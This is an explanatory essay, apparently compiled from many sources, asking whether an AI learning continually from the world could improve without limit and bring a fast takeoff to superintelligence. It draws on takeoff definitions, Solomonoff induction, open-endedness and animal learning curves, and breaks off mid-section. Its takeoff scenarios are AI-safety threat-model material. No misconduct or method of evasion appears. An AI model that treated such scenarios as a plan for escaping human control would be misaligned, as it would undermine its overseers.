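# Could a learning algorithm improve AI indefinitely through interaction with the world, and does that explain fast takeoff?

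## What does it mean for an AI to improve indefinitely by learning from the world?

A learning algorithm is the fixed procedure by which a system changes what it knows or does in response to data or experience. Most AI systems today do most of their learning before release. A company trains a model on a large body of text and practice problems, then deploys it with its knowledge largely fixed. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that if a user explains something to a language model in one conversation, the model will not, by default, remember it in the next. Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after deployment and retains what it learned before, as people do throughout their lives.

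Some forecasters think that an AI with this ability might need little else to become superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. It would keep learning with the same algorithm, much as a new employee becomes good at a job. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, suggested that AIs learning on the job could become superintelligent quite rapidly. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Foom and doom 1*, describes a takeoff from a more brain-like kind of AI than today's language models.

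If they are right, learning could produce a fast takeoff, a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or less. Nobody has observed a fast takeoff, so explaining it can only mean describing a mechanism by which it could happen. The better-known mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the methods used to make AI, so that its successors can improve them further. Distinguishing the two mechanisms requires being precise about what is improving.

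### Knowledge, algorithm and computing power

A doctor who has spent twenty years on the wards recognises diseases she would have missed as a student. Her brain learns in much the same way as it did then, if anything a little more slowly, but she knows far more. A colleague born with a better brain learns as much from fifty cases as other doctors learn from five hundred. He has higher sample efficiency, meaning he needs less data or practice to reach a given level of skill. If a hospital hires more doctors, it treats more patients, though no doctor in it is any better than before.

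An AI can improve by knowing more, by having a better learning algorithm, or by running on more computing power. Learning from the world means gaining knowledge through experience, as a doctor does, whereas recursive self-improvement usually means improving the learning algorithm itself.

The hospital is the weakest part of the comparison, because more computing power can run one copy faster instead of running more copies. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, imagined the same human-level program on hardware a thousand times faster, taking a college course in ten minutes and producing a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks. Such a machine could fairly be called smarter than a person. Hall rightly treated its speed as separate from whether its learning has a limit, because a faster learner with a limit reaches the same limit sooner. Extra chips can also hold a larger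 network, which is more like giving the doctor a bigger brain and may raise the limit itself.

Standard accounts of AI progress mostly track algorithms and computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates yearly gains of about 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending on hardware and 3 times from more efficient algorithms. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give a tenfold yearly increase in what the report calls effective compute. The calculation has no separate term for what a system learns while it works. So a forecaster who expects an AI to reach superintelligence through such learning is relying on something that the usual trend lines do not measure.

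The categories overlap when a learner knows enough to improve the learning algorithm itself. A doctor could study neuroscience until she knew how to design a better brain, and an AI could learn enough on the job to do AI research. The AI would then be using its knowledge to improve its own algorithm or that of its successors. The Alignment Forum's entry on recursive self-improvement illustrates the difference with human history. People have made enormous progress over some fifty thousand years with the same brains, by handing down knowledge and infrastructure. The entry counts that as self-improvement, but not as recursive self-improvement.

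### Three readings of "indefinitely"

"The AI improves indefinitely" can mean that its improvement never stops, has no ceiling, or does not slow down. A simple curve for each claim shows how they differ. Let *t* be the number of days a learner has practised, and let its score be some measure of skill. The formulas are made up, and only the shapes of the curves matter.

| Days of practice (*t*) | Never stops: 100*t*/(*t*+1) | No ceiling: 30 × log₁₀(*t*+1) | Does not slow down: *t* |
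|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90 | 30 | 9 |
| 99 | 99 | 60 | 99 |
| 999 | 99.9 | 90 | 999 |
| 9,999 | 99.99 | 120 | 9,999 |

The learner in the "never stops" column improves every day forever but never scores 100. That score is its asymptote, the level a learning curve approaches but never passes.

The learner in the "no ceiling" column will eventually pass any score, but with steeply diminishing returns. Every 30 points takes ten times as much practice as the previous 30. The learner reaches 100 after about six years, 150 after about 274, and 200 after about 12,700.

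Only the learner in the last column gains as much on its thousandth day as on its first. Such a learner has no ceiling, and a learner with no ceiling never permanently stops improving. But a learner can keep improving forever without passing a ceiling, and one with no ceiling can still gain less each day.

After nine days, the learner with the ceiling is well ahead, and the one that will eventually be far ahead of the others is last. A short record of performance can therefore mislead badly about the long run. A plateau is a period of practice or training in which measured performance stops improving, temporarily or permanently. It can also mislead, because performance can stop improving for a year and later rise past any limit.

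Whether a learner has nearly stopped improving or is still improving tenfold also depends on whether one cares about its score or its errors. If the score is the percentage of patients a doctor diagnoses correctly, going from 99 to 99.9 looks tiny, but it cuts her errors from one patient in a hundred to one in a thousand. Measured by its errors, the learner with the ceiling follows a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in experience cuts the remaining error by the same factor.

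"Does not slow down" needs a further distinction, since growth can hold steady or speed up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, covers the range with one equation. If *A* is a system's capability, its rate of growth is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*,

where *k* is a constant and *r* fixes how strongly present capability helps to produce more. With *r* at 0, capability grows in a straight line. With *r* at 1 it grows exponentially, by a constant percentage. Above 1 the percentage itself keeps rising, and the curve heads for infinity at a finite date, which nobody takes literally. Below 0 growth slows down, yet there is still no ceiling. The essay applies the equation to AI that does AI research, but the same shapes can describe a learner whose knowledge makes further learning easier or harder. It also warns that an exponential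 often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which flattens at some finite level.

How fast a learner improves over calendar time also depends on how quickly it gains experience. Suppose the learner with no ceiling could multiply its total practice by ten each year, because many copies practised at once or because its hardware got faster. It would then gain 30 points every year, even though its returns to practice had not improved. Genewein and colleagues say that capabilities might likewise grow only linearly as effective compute grows exponentially, or might grow in proportion to effective compute, and they do not claim to know which.

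### What counts as a fast takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the usual terms for takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, explains that he measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence.

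Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, proposed defining takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even a slow takeoff would involve growth of about 19 percent a year, the rate at which an economy doubles in four years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an impact, so the world would already be changing wildly before the most powerful systems arrived.

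Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense. He searched estimates of past world output for any doubling in *n* years that was not preceded by a doubling within 4*n* years. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, though records for the older period are sparse. Both took a thousand years or more, so they are precedents for the pattern but hardly for the speed.

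Bostrom's and Christiano's criteria can classify the same takeoff differently. If weaker AI doubled world output in four years, and a laboratory's system then went from human level to superintelligence in three days, the takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's criterion and slow by Christiano's. A laboratory might also produce a superintelligence in a week but keep it out of the economy, in which case it would not affect world output.

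Here, fast takeoff means a rise in capability from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or less. This covers Bostrom's fast takeoff and the quicker end of his moderate one, and it is close to what LessWrong's *AI takeoff* entry calls a hard takeoff, which takes "minutes, days, or months". The wider window is fairer to the claim that learning from the world explains fast takeoff. An AI that has to gather experience from the world could hardly finish in minutes, so Bostrom's narrower definition would nearly rule the claim out by wording alone. The length of a takeoff also depends on how superintelligence is defined. Genewein and colleagues reserve the word for a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is a higher bar than beating the best individuals and would lengthen any takeoff.

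The speed of a takeoff is also separate from its date and its smoothness, as CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, explains. A takeoff that begins in 2060 can be fast, and a fast takeoff can follow a smooth, steep curve with no sudden jump.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of building a machine that learns what it needs from experience is as old as the field. Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers, working at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years to write an adult mind directly. He suggested instead writing a child's mind and educating it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

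Turing split the problem into a child program and an education, which correspond closely to a learning algorithm and its experience. He did not expect to find a good child program at the first attempt. Experimenters would teach one, see how well it learned and try another. He compared this process to a quicker form of evolution. His plan therefore allowed experimenters both to improve the algorithm and to keep it fixed while the machine learned.

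Turing also explained how a machine with fixed rules can do something new. He argued that the rules that change in learning are more modest and temporary than the ones that govern the machine. He invited readers to compare this with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws come and go under it. An unchanging learning algorithm therefore does not by itself prevent unlimited change in what a system knows.

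Turing experimented with teaching by reward and punishment, an early form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. He noted that if the teacher can communicate only this way, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted to add a language for giving instructions.

Turing also compared minds that take off to an atomic pile. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are "subcritical" and respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical and left the question open. A year later, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing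 (1951) argued that experience could turn a comparatively simple machine into a much more elaborate one, and that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He added that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the rival mechanism. He had described it by 1959, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), but the famous version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

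Later writers quote that passage much more often than the rest of the paper. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be an artificial neural network that learned from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor who would treat it much like a child. He also thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. His paper covers knowledge, algorithms and computing power, but he attributes the explosion to the design of new machines.

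Decades of disappointment followed, as learning programs improved for a while and then stopped. By the time Hall reviewed the question, sceptics used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could learn and improve itself without limit. The prospect of continual learning in systems that already know a great deal has revived that belief.

### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the case that learning from the world would bring a fast takeoff runs as follows.

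1. There is a learning algorithm that does not plateau, or at least does not do so until it has carried a system far beyond human ability.
2. The world supplies lessons fast enough. The system can act, see what happens and learn from the result at a rate that allows years of human progress to fit into months.
3. The gains compound, so that what the system has learned speeds up its further learning, or else the distance from human level to superintelligence is short enough to cross quickly without compounding.
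4. Nothing slower holds the process back, such as a shortage of chips, physical experiments that take as long as they take, or people who must give permission.

The steps are largely independent. Someone might believe that an algorithm exists that can improve without limit, but that learning from the world is too slow for it to matter. Rejecting a step also does not rule out a fast takeoff, since AI that does AI research might produce one even if learning on the job levelled off early.

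Improving indefinitely is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff. An algorithm could get far above the best human experts in a month and then stop improving for good, which would be a fast takeoff without indefinite improvement under any of the three readings. The learner that needs 12,700 years to reach a score of 200 has no ceiling, but it improves too slowly for a fast takeoff.

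## Can any learning algorithm improve forever, in theory?

An algorithm can improve forever only if it always has something new to learn, and a fixed environment may not supply it. For example, if a bent coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, the best strategy is to guess heads every time, which is right on 70 percent of the tosses. A good learner finds this strategy within a few hundred tosses and gains nothing from the next million.

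### The ideal learner in a fixed environment

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that predicts each bit in a stream of zeros and ones from the bits before it. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing the stream. Each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that fit the stream badly lose weight as more bits arrive, and the learner averages the programs' predictions by weight.

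Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this learner's errors have a finite total. Let *p*ₜ be the true probability that bit number *t* is a one, given the stream so far, and let *q*ₜ be the learner's estimate. Let *K* be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The theorem, which *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) sets out, is

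Σₜ E[(*q*ₜ − *p*ₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × *K*,

where the sum runs over the whole endless stream and E stands for the expected value.

For an environment with a 1,000-bit program, the right-hand side is about 347. Each estimate that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the left-hand side, so the learner can expect to make at most about 34,700 errors of that size, however long it runs. Its errors therefore have to shrink towards zero. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains, the learner ends up predicting as well as someone who knew the true probabilities from the start. It would still guess wrong on 30 percent of the bent coin's tosses, which is the lowest error rate any predictor can expect.

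The reason for the limit is easiest to see in a stream with no randomness. The learner gives the true 1,000-bit program a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it can never give the actual stream a lower probability than that. Each time the learner gives zero and one equal probability for the next bit, the probability it has given to the stream so far halves, which can happen at most 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* uses this reasoning to show that the number of mistakes is roughly proportional to the length of the program.

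A thousand bits is 125 characters of text. For a program of a billion bits, the error allowance is about 347 million, so a learner in a rich but fixed environment might improve for a very long time before levelling off. The theorem also doesn't specify when the errors occur. Some may come late, when part of the pattern first appears, so even an ideal learner can plateau and then improve again.

No computer can run Solomonoff's learner, because that would require knowing what every possible program will eventually output, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever output anything more. Hall points out that any predictor a computer can run fails on some stream of bits. A program can generate such a stream by running the predictor on the bits so far, finding which bit it predicts is likelier to come next, and outputting the other one. The predictor is then wrong at every step,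 even though the program is barely longer than the predictor itself. So no learner that anyone can build improves in every environment.

Hall still found the ideal encouraging, because nothing seems to prevent better and better approximations to it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) makes that less reassuring. It studies predictors that stay very close to the ideal on average. Some environments are certain to produce histories to which the ideal learner assigned almost no probability, and an approximation can be badly wrong about those histories and still be very close to the ideal on average. In the worst case, its total squared error grows exponentially with the length of the environment's program, whereas the limit on the ideal learner's error grows only in proportion to that length. The error may be much smaller in ordinary environments.

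### Task ceilings and learner ceilings

The person guessing coin tosses levels off at 70 percent because of the coin's randomness. This is a task ceiling, a limit that no learner can pass. A different learner might level off at 60 percent because it can remember only the last few tosses. This is a learner ceiling, and a better memory would raise it. The two kinds of ceiling look the same on a graph of performance.

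In November 2026, an OpenAI model proved a ceiling for matrix multiplication, an operation that computers perform constantly when they run AI models. A matrix is a grid of numbers. The schoolbook way to multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids takes about *n*³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger grid, his method lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024 the best known exponent was about 2.371, and the theoretical minimum seemed to be 2, since the answer alone contains *n*² numbers. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) gave *n*² as the lowest possible value.

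Both numbers changed in the autumn of 2026. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that in October OpenAI published a method, found by one of its AI models, that lowers the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 OpenAI published the proof that no method can go lower, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The Lean version covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, and the paper's full theorem also allows division, according to the Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). By that theorem, any method built from the four arithmetic operations needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions and subtractions it uses. For grids with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications,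 and no such method can use fewer than 500 million multiplications or divisions.

In the decade before 2024, new records lowered the exponent by less than 0.01 in total. It then fell by 0.12, to the floor that the November proof established. The people searching and their techniques had been limiting progress, though the earlier plateau could reasonably have suggested that the task was nearly exhausted. A plateau on its own is therefore weak evidence of a task ceiling. It takes a proof or a better learner to show whether the limit is in the task or in the learner.

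A task ceiling also applies only to the quantity it limits. The exponent describes how the work grows for very large grids, so a limit on it still leaves room for improvement at particular sizes. Strassen's method multiplies two four-by-four grids with 49 multiplications, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers, as Kasanmascheff notes.

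Whether learning can produce superintelligence depends on how far people are from the best possible performance. No AI can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, who already plays it perfectly. If most valuable intellectual work were like that, learning could not take an AI far beyond people. The matrix multiplication record suggests that experts in at least one well-studied field were further from that limit than they seemed.

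### Environments that never run out

No real learner will finish mathematics, even though its rules are fixed. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list can prove every truth of arithmetic. Even a single set of axioms has infinitely many theorems, and finding their proofs takes work. Solomonoff's learner avoids that work because his theorem assumes it has unlimited computing power. A real learner has to use some of its limited computing power to work out each consequence of the rules it already knows.

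Settling one mathematical question often produces others. The proof about matrix multiplication relies on a lower bound on the size of any circuit that checks a list for duplicates. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed while reading the proof that this bound was a major result in its own right. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to the length of the list, and the new one grows faster.

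An endless supply of problems is not enough, though. There are infinitely many sums to add up, but a pupil who has mastered addition learns nothing from doing more of them. The problems must be new to the learner in a way that it can learn from, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned that requirement into a definition. They consider a system that produces a sequence of items, which might be scientific papers, game strategies or aircraft designs, and an observer who tries to predict them. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output meets two conditions:

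- **Novelty.** For every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- **Learnability.** For every *T* and every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Seeing more of the sequence always helps to predict what comes later.

A television showing random static fails the first condition, because once the observer knows that the dots are random, there is nothing more to find out. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of static, each one is new to the observer, but the earlier ones don't help predict the next, so the second condition fails.

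Open-endedness also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could never learn the principles behind the designs, an engineering student could learn from them for years, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. An AI that keeps improving can therefore run out of things to learn from an environment that once seemed endless. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion simulated tasks and whose behaviour stopped showing much that was new after about a month.

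The definition is weaker than it may sound. Novelty requires some later item to be harder to predict, but the difference can be tiny. Errors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would satisfy it. An open-ended environment therefore always has something left to learn, but it may be very little.

Competition between learners also supplies novelty, because each improvement by one gives the other a new problem. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended for human observers. People who study its games play better against it, and further training produces strategies that beat them again. Improvement at Go has a limit, since the game has a finite number of positions and a perfect strategy exists, but no person or program is known to have reached it.

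Progress in a competition can be hard to see from the score. Two evenly matched players who improve at the same rate will each keep winning half their games. Players may also keep adapting without making any progress. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can adapt to each other's habits forever without either becoming a better player than someone who picks at random.

### A world larger than the learner

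The physical world is a richer source of novelty than any game, partly because it is so much bigger than anything that learns in it. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, called this the big world hypothesis in 2024. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes them as saying that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". They expect this to remain true even if computing power keeps growing exponentially. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton's simple reason was that the world contains many other agents. Someone pitching to investors would like to know what the investors are thinking, and no simulation can supply that.

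*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this view with the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that AI models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, a learner might eventually understand the process that generates its experience and have little left to learn. But even a learner with a complete theory of physics would still have to discover particular facts about the world, such as who is in the room, and work out what the theory implies for anything complicated.

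A learner much smaller than its world cannot master it. Consider a delivery robot that can store 1,000 addresses in a city with 100,000, and that moves to a different district every month. If it fills its memory in the first month and then stops learning, it will be nearly useless in the second. The best it can do is replace old addresses with new ones as it moves. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a small agent has to select what to take in, keep and discard. Reinforcement learning researchers call this continual updating "tracking", as opposed to converging on a fixed solution.

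The robot never stops learning, but after ten years it makes deliveries no better than it did after two, because its performance depends on how much it can store at once, and that has not changed. Continual learning can be necessary just to keep performance from getting worse.

The standard formal definition of continual learning has the same feature. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, start with a set of fixed ways of behaving, which they call a basis. For a neural network, the basis might contain one way of behaving for each possible setting of its internal numbers, or weights. Learning means switching between members of the basis in response to experience. An agent stops learning if, from some point on, it behaves forever like a single member. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents never stop,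 or, in symbols, if

every λ* in Λ* never reaches Λ_B,

where Λ_B is the basis and Λ* is the set of agents with the best possible performance.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a small grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, the version has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, and the agent is not told. They compared two forms of a standard learning method. One kept adjusting at a constant rate, and the other adjusted less and less until it settled. Over 250 runs, the one that kept adjusting earned more reward on average. But it was relearning ten small worlds again and again, not becoming more and more capable. The definition also assumes that performance has an upper limit.

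Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the basis. An agent with enough memory could store all ten versions and recognise the current one from recent experience. If the basis included that complete strategy, the best agent could adopt it once and never change again. Abel and colleagues prove that a different choice of basis can usually turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. They argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit what anyone can build. On this view, the need for endless learning comes largely from the learner's limits.

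An agent could grow larger than a simulated game, but not larger than a world that includes it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that such an agent must be smaller than its environment, and so cannot hold an accurate and detailed model of all of it. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) modelled such an agent mathematically as a small program running inside a much larger computation. They measured its adaptability by how complex its future behaviour is and how much its past helps to predict that behaviour. They proved that an agent's size limits its score on this measure, that a larger agent can score higher, and that an agent that stops learning always scores below the best it could achieve.

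The last result depends largely on how the score is measured. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate it by comparing the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy, so an agent that stops learning scores zero by construction. The result about size is more useful here because it describes a ceiling that rises with the learner's capacity (its memory and computing power) but not with more experience.

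### The bootstrap fallacy

Even if the world always offers more to learn, a sceptic may doubt that a system can make itself smarter than it was at the start, arguing that a program contains only the intelligence its programmers put in. Hall examined this objection in detail. He used "universality" to mean a level of ability from which a learner could improve without limit, and asked whether anything has it. He distinguished this from the ability to build one's equal. People might one day build an AI as intelligent as themselves, and that AI might build another, without either being able to build something more intelligent.

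The record of early AI is one argument against universality. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside an area their designers had defined, and general programs acquired new abilities only when someone programmed them in. Hall thought that AM and Eurisko, two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, came closest to overcoming these limits. Both seemed to work well at first, then stopped making progress. Hall conceded that the evidence up to 2007 favoured the sceptics, but the failure of particular machines does not show that every possible machine must fail.

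A second, more general argument is that there must be a limit to how much any learner fast enough to be useful can improve. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others, because any set of observations fits infinitely many explanations. With a weak bias, a system can learn almost anything, but too slowly to be useful. Strengthening the bias speeds up learning, but only in the kinds of situation that the bias suits.

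Hall replied that a general learner can acquire its bias through experience. Individual scientists often get stuck with the wrong bias, but a community can try many and keep those that work. Solomonoff's learner is an extreme case, because its bias toward short programs rules out no computable explanation. The argument from bias therefore shows that more general learners need more time, but it does not prove that their improvement has a ceiling.

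The most precise version of the bootstrap objection concerns information. Suppose a program runs with no input and no randomness. Anyone could then reproduce its entire state at any moment from the original program and the number of steps it has run. If a 1,000-bit program has run for a trillion steps, about 1,040 bits are enough to describe its state, 1,000 for the program and 40 for the number of steps. In this sense, the program has added almost no information to what its programmers gave it.

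A learner in the world can escape this limit because its observations bring in information that was not in its program. But that information has to be of the kind that Hughes and colleagues call learnable. Random static carries more information per second than almost any other signal, yet a learner can learn almost nothing from it.

Computation can also make a system more capable without adding any information. The rules of Go fit on a page, and the best move in every position follows from them, yet a player who knows only the rules plays terribly. A program could become far stronger by playing against itself for a month without outside input. Similarly, the exponent 9/4 always followed from the definition of matrix multiplication, but finding it took 57 years of work after Strassen. The Go program's final state has a short description, but recovering the state from that description requires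 repeating the whole computation. The bootstrap objection's premise that a closed system cannot create information is true, but its conclusion that such a system cannot become smarter is false.

The sealed program does have a limit if its memory is finite. A memory of *N* bits has only 2^*N* possible states, so the program must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Input from the world can break the cycle, but it doesn't add states, so it doesn't increase how much the program can store at any one time.

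Hall concluded that universality is possible. His main example was the scientific community, which has no obvious upper limit on what it can learn, and he suggested evolution as another possible example. He argued that evolution also searches a space of possibilities that grows as its creations become more complex, so by the sceptic's reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Both examples show that a process can continue far past the point where a sceptic would have expected it to stop, but not that it will never stop, since a learner with a distant limit would have the same record so far. They also don't show that improvement would be fast, since evolution took billions of years. Hall expected unlimited improvement to require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so he predicted a slower takeoff than others feared.

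### What endless improvement requires

An algorithm can improve without limit only if it always has new tasks that it can learn from. Mathematics provides them, and the world probably does too for any learner that is part of it. But the learner also needs to find out how well it is doing. A doctor who never hears what happened to her patients could see ten thousand of them and learn little about which diagnoses were right. In mathematics a computer can check each step of a proof, and in Go the rules determine who has won. In other areas, feedback may come years later or not at all.

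Solomonoff's theorem assumes unusually good conditions, because the learner sees the right answer after every prediction and the whole stream follows rules that a program can describe. Real experience mixes patterns with much that follows no pattern. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, studied streams in which only some bits follow a rule, such as a stream where every second bit repeats the one before it. The ideal learner still becomes nearly certain about the bits that follow the rule. For some rules, however, its errors on those bits add up without limit, and the upper bound on its squared errors grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program.

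The learner's capacity also has to keep growing, or it will lose old knowledge as it gains new knowledge, like the delivery robot. The algorithm can stay the same while someone adds memory and processors. This growth must presumably end at some point, because the matter and energy within reach are finite, so a learner could improve forever only in theory. That limit is distant and has little bearing on whether an AI could far exceed human ability.

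Even a very simple fixed algorithm can improve forever if it has the tasks, feedback and capacity it needs. For example, a program can generate every possible string of symbols, starting with the shortest, and use a proof checker to test each one. When a string is a valid proof, the program stores the theorem, adding memory as needed. The program barely counts as a learner, since no proof helps it find the next, but it will eventually find every theorem that has a proof, and there are infinitely many of them. If it uses ten different symbols and tests a trillion strings a second, it will take one second to test all the strings of 12 symbols, about three years for those of 20, and about 32 billion years for those of 30.

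## Why do animals stop improving with practice?

Animals have been learning from the world for hundreds of millions of years, but their improvement with practice levels off. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever becomes quicker and more reliable for a while, then gets no better with another month of practice. Such plateaus could mean that every learning algorithm eventually stops producing improvement, or they could come from small brains and short lives, which an AI need not have.

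### The standard learning curve

When a bell regularly rings before a dog gets food, the dog learns a lot from the first few rings and very little from the hundredth. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner described this pattern with a rule that Navarro, in *RW1972*, calls the most influential model of associative learning. With a single signal, such as the bell, the rule is

Δ*V* = *αβ*(*λ* − *V*).

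Here *V* is how strongly the dog expects food when it hears the bell, Δ*V* is the change in that expectation after one trial, and *λ* is the strongest expectation that the food can produce. The numbers *α* and *β* depend on the bell and the food. Their product is the share of the gap between *V* and *λ* that each trial closes.

If the share is 0.2, the first trial takes the dog from zero to 20 percent of the ceiling. The second adds a fifth of the remaining 80 percent, bringing it to 36 percent. After *n* trials the dog has reached 1 − 0.8ⁿ of the ceiling, which rises with every trial but never reaches 100 percent. It is 89 percent after 10 trials and 99 percent after 20.

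The ceiling in this rule depends on the food, so a bigger meal raises *λ* and the dog starts learning again. If the food stops coming, *λ* falls to zero and the same rule makes the expectation fade. When there are several signals, the *V* in the brackets is the expectation they produce together. If a light already predicts the food perfectly, the dog therefore learns nothing from a bell that rings at the same time. In this model an animal stops learning because nothing surprises it any more, which is a task ceiling that a cleverer dog would also have.

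Individual animals often don't follow the smooth curve. *The Learning Curve* (Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam, 2004) examined records of single animals from several standard experiments, including pigeons learning to peck a lit key and mice learning to find a platform hidden in a pool. Many showed little change at first, then abruptly reached about the level they would keep. The smooth curve appeared when researchers averaged the records of animals that had improved at different times.

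Suppose that 100 pigeons each switch from never pecking to always pecking in a single trial, and that on every trial a fifth of those that haven't yet switched do so. Twenty switch on the first trial, 16 on the second and about 13 on the third. The average pecking rate rises to 20, 36 and then 49 percent, which matches the Rescorla-Wagner curve with a learning rate of 0.2, even though each pigeon goes directly from 0 to 100 percent.

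The level at which a group's learning curve flattens can also mislead, because it may not match the performance of any individual. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* reports that most bees began responding to a signal early and kept responding, while some never responded at all. The group's final response rate was very nearly the share of bees that responded multiplied by how reliably they did so. If 70 percent of the bees respond 90 percent of the time and the rest never respond, the group's curve flattens at 63 percent.

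The jumps do not refute the Rescorla-Wagner rule, though. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, found that rats learning when to approach a food dispenser often started late and then improved fairly gradually. A smooth learning curve fitted their behaviour well if each rat did not respond until its expectation passed a threshold. If each trial closed a fifth of the gap between expectation and its ceiling, and the threshold were half the ceiling, a rat would seem to have learned nothing for three trials and would start responding after the fourth.

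Psychologists in the 1930s argued about what animals do before they succeed at a task, according to the review *Slow or sudden* (2022). Some thought the animals were learning by trial and error, and others thought they were testing hypotheses. On either view, an animal can be learning while its performance isn't improving.

### The chimpanzee whose sentences did not grow

Language leaves far more room for improvement than pecking a key does. In the 1960s and 1970s, several teams tried to teach apes language, using signs or plastic tokens because apes can't articulate many speech sounds. Some of the researchers concluded that their apes combined words by grammatical rules, as children do. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) tested that conclusion in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* by raising a chimpanzee among people who signed to him and recording what he signed back.

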